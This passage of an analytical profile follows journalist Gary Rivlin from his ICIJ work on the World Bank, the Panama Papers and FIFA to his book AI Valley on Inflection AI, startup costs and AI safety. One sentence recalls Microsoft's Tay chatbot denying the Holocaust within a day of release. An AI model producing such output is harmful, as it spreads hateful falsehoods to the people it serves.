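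Rivlin's emphasis on the owners' character is harder to test with so few businesses. The chocolate makers had struggled for years until the aftermath of George Floyd's killing in 2020 brought them sudden sales and attention from Martha Stewart, which had little to do with their fortitude. Most small businesses also survived the pandemic, according to *Small business in times of distress*, a JPMorgan Chase report by Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua. The report found that government support may have delayed some closures until 2022. A book about the first two years could easily miss those closures.

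### Editing "Evicted and Abandoned"

Four months before *Katrina* came out, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation that Rivlin had helped edit. The ICIJ organizes cross-border investigations with partner news outlets. This one examined the World Bank, which lends governments money for projects such as dams and roads. The bank has rules to protect people who lose homes, land or income to the projects it finances. More than 50 journalists spent 11 months investigating whether the bank followed those rules.

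ICIJ's *Evicted and Abandoned* (2015) estimated that World Bank projects had "physically or economically displaced" 3.4 million people over a decade, and found that the bank regularly broke its own rules. The reporters built a database from thousands of the bank's public documents and reported from countries including Ethiopia, Nigeria and Peru. When ICIJ and its partner HuffPost sent the bank their findings before publication, the bank admitted poor oversight and promised reforms. According to Type Investigations, the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said the findings of its own review "caused me deep concern".

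The 3.4 million figure includes economically displaced people, some of whom kept their homes but lost farmland or part of their living. Some of those who had to move may have resettled successfully. *The Guardian*, one of the partners, reported that the projects had forced all 3.4 million from their homes. In the Tow Center's *III. Impact*, two of the investigation's managers recall that the bank complained and the newspaper corrected its article.

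Rivlin describes himself as story editor on the Panama Papers project. The ICIJ lists him among seven editors, which confirms that he worked on it but does not show which articles he handled.

### The Panama Papers

The ICIJ's next large project was the Panama Papers, an investigation of about 11.5 million leaked files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm. The firm set up and administered offshore companies, which are registered in places where their owners do not live or do business, often for secrecy or low tax. Owning one is usually legal. The owners' names are kept secret by listing other companies or hired stand-ins in public records instead. In one case, the footballer Leonardo Ulloa signed over his image rights to a company registered in New York. Two companies in Samoa were listed as its director and shareholder, while somebody else held the power to act for it.

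A confidential source first gave the files to Bastian Obermayer and Frederik Obermaier, reporters at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They shared them with the ICIJ, which brought in more than 100 other news organizations. The project then had journalists who could read the documents in Russian, Mandarin or Arabic and who might recognize local names unfamiliar to the reporters in Munich.

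The teams started work in early 2015. They searched the files, posted what they found in a private online newsroom and looked for outside documents and people to confirm it. ICIJ's *Panama Papers wins Pulitzer Prize* reports that they had shared 11,816 findings, questions and other messages in more than 130 discussion groups. All the partners held their stories until April 3, 2016, when they began publishing together. The files connected offshore companies to more than 140 politicians, and Iceland's prime minister resigned. Within about a year, authorities in 79 countries had opened more than 150 inquiries, audits and investigations.

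### The FIFA story

Rivlin's ICIJ page lists only one story, *Leak Ties Ethics Guru to Three Men Charged in FIFA Scandal*, published that first day. He wrote it with Marcos García Rey and Michael Hudson, who had managed "Evicted and Abandoned". The year before, the US Justice Department had accused officials of FIFA, which governs world soccer, of taking bribes from businessmen who wanted broadcasting rights. FIFA's ethics committee had since banned several senior executives. One of the committee's members was Juan Pedro Damiani, a Uruguayan lawyer and the president of the soccer club Peñarol.

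The files tied Damiani's law firm to Eugenio Figueredo, a former FIFA vice president whom US prosecutors had charged with wire fraud and money laundering. The firm had worked for at least seven offshore companies connected to him. Figueredo owned five and held power of attorney over the sixth, and he and members of his family were officers and directors of the seventh.

The firm had also acted as an intermediary for Cross Trading, a company linked to Hugo and Mariano Jinkis, a father and son accused of paying tens of millions of dollars in bribes for broadcasting rights. Cross Trading began on the Pacific island of Niue in 1998 and moved to Nevada in 2006. The reporters found a record that at one point named Damiani as the company's "principal beneficiary", but they wrote that its meaning was unclear and that it might have been a temporary label during the move.

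The reporters had found a possible conflict of interest, because Damiani helped to judge soccer officials and his firm had done business with some of the accused. None of this showed that Damiani or his firm had broken the law, as the article said near the top. His firm was a go-between for hundreds of Mossack Fonseca companies, so these clients were not unusual for it.

The timing of Damiani's disclosure made the conflict more serious. Police had arrested Figueredo in May 2015. On March 17, 2016, the ICIJ and its partners sent Damiani detailed questions about the companies. The next day he told the ethics committee about his past business ties to Figueredo, and it opened a preliminary investigation. He told the reporters that his firm did not maintain "any professional relationship" with anyone indicted in the American case and that he had taken a lead in reporting corruption at FIFA, but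 he did not answer their question about past relationships. The article does not establish why he waited, but the sequence strongly suggests that the questions prompted his disclosure.

The rest of the article is less even. Its best example is the Spanish club Real Sociedad. Spanish authorities were told that the striker Darko Kovacevic earned about $2,000 a month in the 2006–2007 season, but the files recorded payments of roughly $1.4 million for him through a Dutch company. The gap between the two figures is evidence of possible tax avoidance. The golfer Nick Faldo, by contrast, appears only because he once owned a company in the British Virgin Islands, and nothing in the article suggests he misused it.

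ICIJ's *Panama Papers Spark High-Level FIFA Resignation and Swiss Police Raid* reports that Damiani resigned from the ethics committee within days, which FIFA confirmed. Swiss police also searched the offices of UEFA, European soccer's governing body, partly because of other Panama Papers reporting on a 2006 broadcasting contract. UEFA denied that any of its officials had taken a bribe.

In 2017 the Panama Papers won the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes name three winners, the ICIJ, the newspaper company McClatchy and the *Miami Herald*, for a series by "more than 300 reporters on six continents" that exposed how offshore tax havens work and how large they are. The ICIJ puts the team at more than 400, including editors, programmers and fact checkers. The organizations had entered the series for International Reporting, but the Pulitzer board moved it. The FIFA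 story did not win a separate prize, and Rivlin accurately writes on his website that he "shared a piece of a Pulitzer Prize".

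## How he came to report on generative AI, and what he concluded

Rivlin left the Silicon Valley beat in the mid-2000s, and most of his reporting over the next fifteen years was about lenders, floods and tax havens. He went back after OpenAI, a San Francisco startup, released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Part of the attraction was that people could now talk to a computer in ordinary language. He told the radio host Dave Davies that this idea fascinated him and that he had found programming in Fortran "so frustrating". The transcript is in Fresh Air's *Karen Russell's 'The Antidote' is an American epic* (2025), which takes its title from a book review in the same episode.

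Rivlin also had a contact in Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn founder who had talked to him about Google for *The New York Times* in 2005. Hoffman sent an email announcing his first new company since LinkedIn. That email set off Rivlin's reporting, according to *AI Valley: The Race for Dominance and the Dialogue We Need to Have* (2025), a write-up of a talk Rivlin gave at the venture capital firm NFX. The company was Inflection AI, which Hoffman started in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. Rivlin may therefore have found his main character some months before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject.

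Hoffman suited Rivlin's habit of telling a story through people. He had been one of OpenAI's first backers in 2015, sat on Microsoft's board, and now had an AI startup of his own. Rivlin gained access to both Inflection and OpenAI through him, according to the publisher's description in New Books Network's *Gary Rivlin, "AI Valley"*. According to KQED's *Artificial Intelligence's Promises and Perils with Gary Rivlin*, he spent more than a year shadowing founders and investors. The introduction to *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, Rivlin's own summary of the book, gives "two-plus years" for the reporting as a whole. Both figures can be right, since the first covers only the shadowing. The book was published in March 2025.

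Rivlin also tells the early history of AI through Frank Rosenblatt and Marvin Minsky. In the late 1950s Rosenblatt pioneered neural networks, programs that improve with training instead of following fixed instructions. Minsky wanted people to write out the rules, and Rivlin thinks Minsky discredited Rosenblatt's idea so thoroughly that he delayed progress by about half a century. That seems too much to blame on one man, and at NFX Rivlin himself also attributed the delay to a decades-long shortage of the large amounts of computing power and digital data that neural networks need. Inflection could not afford enough computing power either.

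### Inflection and the cost of compute

Rivlin was looking for the next Google or Facebook and planned to follow three startups: Inflection, the text-to-video company Runway, and a lesser-known underdog. By the time he finished, he said on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 533*, he had "realized that the next Google was probably going to be Google".

His reason was the cost of starting a company. In *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"*, an excerpt from the book, he recalls that a dot-com in the 1990s had to hire many programmers and buy expensive equipment. By the mid-2000s, a startup could hire programmers in India or Eastern Europe for much less and rent its computers over the internet, so a few people with a laptop could challenge a large company. Generative AI made startups expensive again. OpenAI offered Ilya Sutskever, a researcher at Google, $1.9 million a year plus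 stock, and compute cost even more than staff. Rivlin told the host of unSILOed that a company needed tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train and run its models at the start of 2023, and billions by the end of 2024.

Inflection raised more than $1.5 billion and built a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence". The founders wanted it to be as good at handling feelings as at answering questions. *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot* (Rivlin, 2025) describes how a "personality team", which included two linguists and the former creative director of an advertising agency, worked on this. The team first listed traits to encourage, such as kindness, and traits to avoid, such as arrogance. People then gave Pi's answers numerical scores. An algorithm used the scores to adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones, and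 the team repeated the process. Rivlin writes on his website that he loved Pi, but he also quoted to Davies the sociologist Sherry Turkle's remark that "the performance of empathy is not empathy".

By early 2024, Inflection's founders had calculated that they needed another $2 billion for the next twelve months, and perhaps $4 billion or $6 billion after that. Microsoft, Google and Meta could pay such sums from their cash reserves. In March, Suleyman and his co-founder Karén Simonyan left for Microsoft, which also hired nearly all of Inflection's 70 employees. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inflection AI*, Microsoft paid the company $650 million to license its technology, and Inflection used the money to reimburse investors, though the fee was less than half of what they had put in. What was left of the company shifted its focus to customer service bots.

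Microsoft had obtained the people and the technology without buying the company. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2024) called this a "clever sleight of hand" when regulators were watching the big technology companies closely. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal still counted as a merger, but allowed it because Inflection had such a small share of the British consumer market.

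Rivlin presents Inflection as a victim of costs that no startup could meet. Cost clearly mattered, but the company broke up for other reasons too. He says its chatbot, Pi, had millions of devoted users, but the introduction to his own magazine excerpt says it failed to gain market share. Investors are less likely to put another $2 billion into a chatbot that is losing to its rivals. Microsoft also had a reason to want Suleyman. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. Fortune (2026) reports that this shook Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had bet heavily on OpenAI, and that Suleyman became his "Plan B".

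Money and talent did not always help the big companies. Rivlin told Davies that Google had an internal equivalent of ChatGPT around 2020 but was too frightened to release it. The big companies all remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began denying the Holocaust within a day of its release. OpenAI had less reputation to lose and fewer layers of management, so it went first. Rivlin thought Google's real advantage was that it could lose money on AI for five years or more, which few startups could do.

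### Hoffman as a source

Hoffman co-founded the startup at the center of *AI Valley*, sat on the board of Microsoft, which hired its staff, and had invested in the startup's best-known rival. The columnist in Advisor Perspectives thought Hoffman might have been pivotal in the Microsoft deal. A writer who depends on him for access may come to see events from his side.

The excerpt about OpenAI shows how this can happen. In 2018 Altman calls Hoffman in a panic because Elon Musk, OpenAI's main backer, is cutting off his support. Hoffman promises another $10 million, joins the board, and later leads the first round of commercial investment. Rivlin quotes Altman and Hoffman directly but names no source for Musk's private opinion that OpenAI had no chance of success. Hoffman comes across as the rescuer, but Rivlin is also sarcastic about the first commercial investors' terms. OpenAI said it had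 capped their profits, and he points out that the cap was 100 times their money. Goldman (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* that Hoffman made his commercial investment through his nonprofit foundation, so any gains will go to his philanthropy.

A bigger problem is that Rivlin's main conclusion is also Hoffman's explanation for what went wrong. When Goldman asked Hoffman whether he was disappointed about Inflection, he said he was, but that startups could not train such large models, "at least in the space we were in". This explanation suits Inflection's founders because it means the company could have failed even if they made no mistakes. Costs did rise, but a reporter who had spent that year with a startup that survived might have asked more about Inflection's own decisions.

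Rivlin disagreed with Hoffman on some questions. Hoffman opposed releasing powerful models for anyone to download because, as he puts it in Rivlin's *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups* (2026), they would also be "available to criminals and terrorists and rogue states". At NFX, Rivlin called Meta's decision to release its models this way "brilliant". His greatest worry about AI is the power of a few large companies, including the one that Hoffman helps to direct.

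The published praise for *AI Valley* is mostly about the storytelling. Rivlin's website quotes the technology writer Steven Levy, who called it "a ripping read for humans", along with an Indian review that described it as a thriller and a Korean one that described it as a masterpiece. None of these quotes mentions Hoffman's role. John Batchelor, who interviewed Rivlin for *The Trillion Dollar A.I. Race*, described the book's Hoffman as a polymath who charms people. Batchelor meant this as a compliment, but a source's charm is also a reason to check what he says more carefully.

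### Zoomers, bloomers and doomers

Rivlin takes the terms "zoomer" and "bloomer" from Hoffman. Zoomers want AI developed as fast as possible, without government interference. Bloomers expect great benefits but want sensible safeguards. Doomers, a more widely used term, fear that AI will end in catastrophe. Rivlin told the unSILOed host "I'm not a doomer", and at NFX he sided with the bloomers.

Rivlin is a more anxious bloomer than Hoffman. He expects AI to speed up the discovery of vaccines and therapies, and sees a lot of truth in the prediction that far fewer people will die of most cancers. But when Davies asked how his optimism compared with Hoffman's, he said, "I just don't know how bad the bad is going to be."

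In *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, he argues that safety now comes a "distant second" to making money. His best evidence is how AI companies treated their early promises. DeepMind's founders turned down more money from Facebook because they did not trust it, and sold their company to Google for $650 million in 2014. They insisted that Google never use their AI for surveillance or military purposes and that it set up an independent ethics board. By early 2025, Rivlin writes, Google had dropped both commitments. OpenAI started as a nonprofit so that investors could not push it to put profit first, then created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said that "handwringing about safety" would not win the AI revolution, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

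These examples show that companies gave up safeguards once they became expensive. They do not show how carefully the companies still tested their models, a separate part of safety that Rivlin, as a business reporter, had less to say about.

Rivlin did not support the people who called for a pause in AI development after ChatGPT came out. In the 1990s he had watched bookstores and media companies wish in vain that the web would go away, and he concluded that society should adapt to AI and not try to stop it. The comparison is weaker than he makes it sound, because those businesses were only hoping, whereas a pause would be a government rule or an agreement among the few companies able to build the most advanced models. Such a pause might well fail, but the history of the web is poor evidence of whether it would.

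Rivlin wants modest rules. He approved of President Biden's 2023 order, since repealed by President Trump, which required companies to have outsiders try to make their most advanced models misbehave and to share the results with the government. His argument for regulation is partly commercial. He argues that people feared the dangerous early railroads but embraced them once the government had made rules. At NFX, he said that AI companies are asking customers for their personal information, and that people will not use a product they do not trust.

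Rivlin usually begins his list of worries about AI with weapons and surveillance. He also fears AI systems that learn human prejudices and help decide who gets a job interview or how long a prison sentence should be. He imagines thieves using AI to take a trillion dollars from the world's monetary system before anybody notices, or someone engineering a pandemic. But he told Davies that his biggest fear may be "so much power in the hands of few people". In his view, technology billionaires were courting Trump because a few million dollars was a small price for being left alone.

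He gives much less weight to the possibility of AI itself taking over. He accepts that it could happen, though only in the long term, and would rather deal with dangers "within the line of sight". Davies had opened the interview with a 2022 poll in which half of the AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humanity going extinct because it could not control AI. Rivlin did not say why he thought they were wrong about the danger, or why it had to be far off.

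His comments on how the technology works are less reliable than those on the business. He warned Davies about models that are "constantly improving in ways we don't understand". In the book he describes GPT-4-era systems more carefully, and notes that OpenAI designed its model so that it could not improve itself, which limited its power.

Rivlin has a personal stake in the copyright dispute. At NFX he said Meta had trained its Llama model on all ten of his earlier books without paying him. He hoped for a system that would give authors their "fractions of a penny", but admitted he would have been really annoyed if Meta had left his books out.

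### His forecasts

In his 2025 summary of the book, Rivlin predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not be booking our flights or handling our calendars by the end of the year. He seems to have been right about most people's habits, but he underestimated what agents could do. On January 23, 2026, The Free Press published an essay by Molly Cantillon, who had given AI her passwords, her calendar and her money, and loved the result. Her experience is weak evidence of how common this was, but she could hardly have done it if the technology had still been years away.

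He also predicted that AI would not revolutionize the world in two years, a period that ends in the spring of 2027. So far, the figures for ordinary businesses support his prediction. International Business Times' *The AI Productivity Boom Is Hiding an Operations Problem* (2026) cites the World Economic Forum as finding that about two-thirds of firms actively use AI, yet roughly 89 percent had seen no measurable gain in labor productivity over the past three years. However, most of that period came before the best current models, so the figure may understate AI's current effect on productivity.

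AI has moved faster in research than Rivlin expected. He thought it would change science in 10 or 15 years. Less than two years after he made that forecast, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is an advance in only one branch of science.

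The proof is also evidence against his description of chatbots as parrots that repeat words "randomly" and understand nothing. He had good reason to doubt that description even in 2025. In the same interview, he described a demonstration at Bill Gates's house in September 2022, when an OpenAI model got the top score on an advanced high school biology exam. Gates had chosen biology because the exam tests analysis as well as memory.

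Anthropic is also the hardest case for Rivlin's view of startups. In 2025 he cited it as a company that had raised about $20 billion, would need more, and was still years from making a profit. He worried that innovative startups would "have to be gobbled up just to survive". Instead of being acquired, Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

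But it got there with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, not in the way that garage startups once did. Microsoft had likewise invested $13 billion in OpenAI by mid-2023, according to people familiar with the partnership whom BusinessLIVE (2023) cites. Rivlin was right that a startup could no longer compete without enormous sums, but he underestimated how willing the giants would be to fund companies they did not own, and how much those companies could then be worth.

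Rivlin compares the AI boom with the dot-com boom. The claims people made for the internet in the late 1990s came true, he says, but they took 15 or 20 years to do so, and investors who expected to get rich overnight lost their money. In 2023 he saw the same overheated talk about AI, and investors were again willing to fund companies that had only a vague idea of how they would make money. Venture capitalists put roughly $160 billion into AI startups in 2023 and 2024, according to TWiT's *The AI Revolution*, a recap of one of his interviews that AI wrote and people edited. Rivlin puts the figure for all startups in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, at more than $100 billion.

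Since the book came out, a difference between the AI and dot-com booms has become clearer. Many dot-coms never had much revenue, but the journalist Derek Thompson writes that record spending on AI in 2026 has come with a similarly historic surge in revenue, which has made him less confident that AI is a bubble. Investors could still lose heavily if spending outruns that revenue. Rivlin's 2026 article on startups, which the Independent Media Institute adapted from the 2025 book, repeats the dot-com parallels but does not cover the new revenue.
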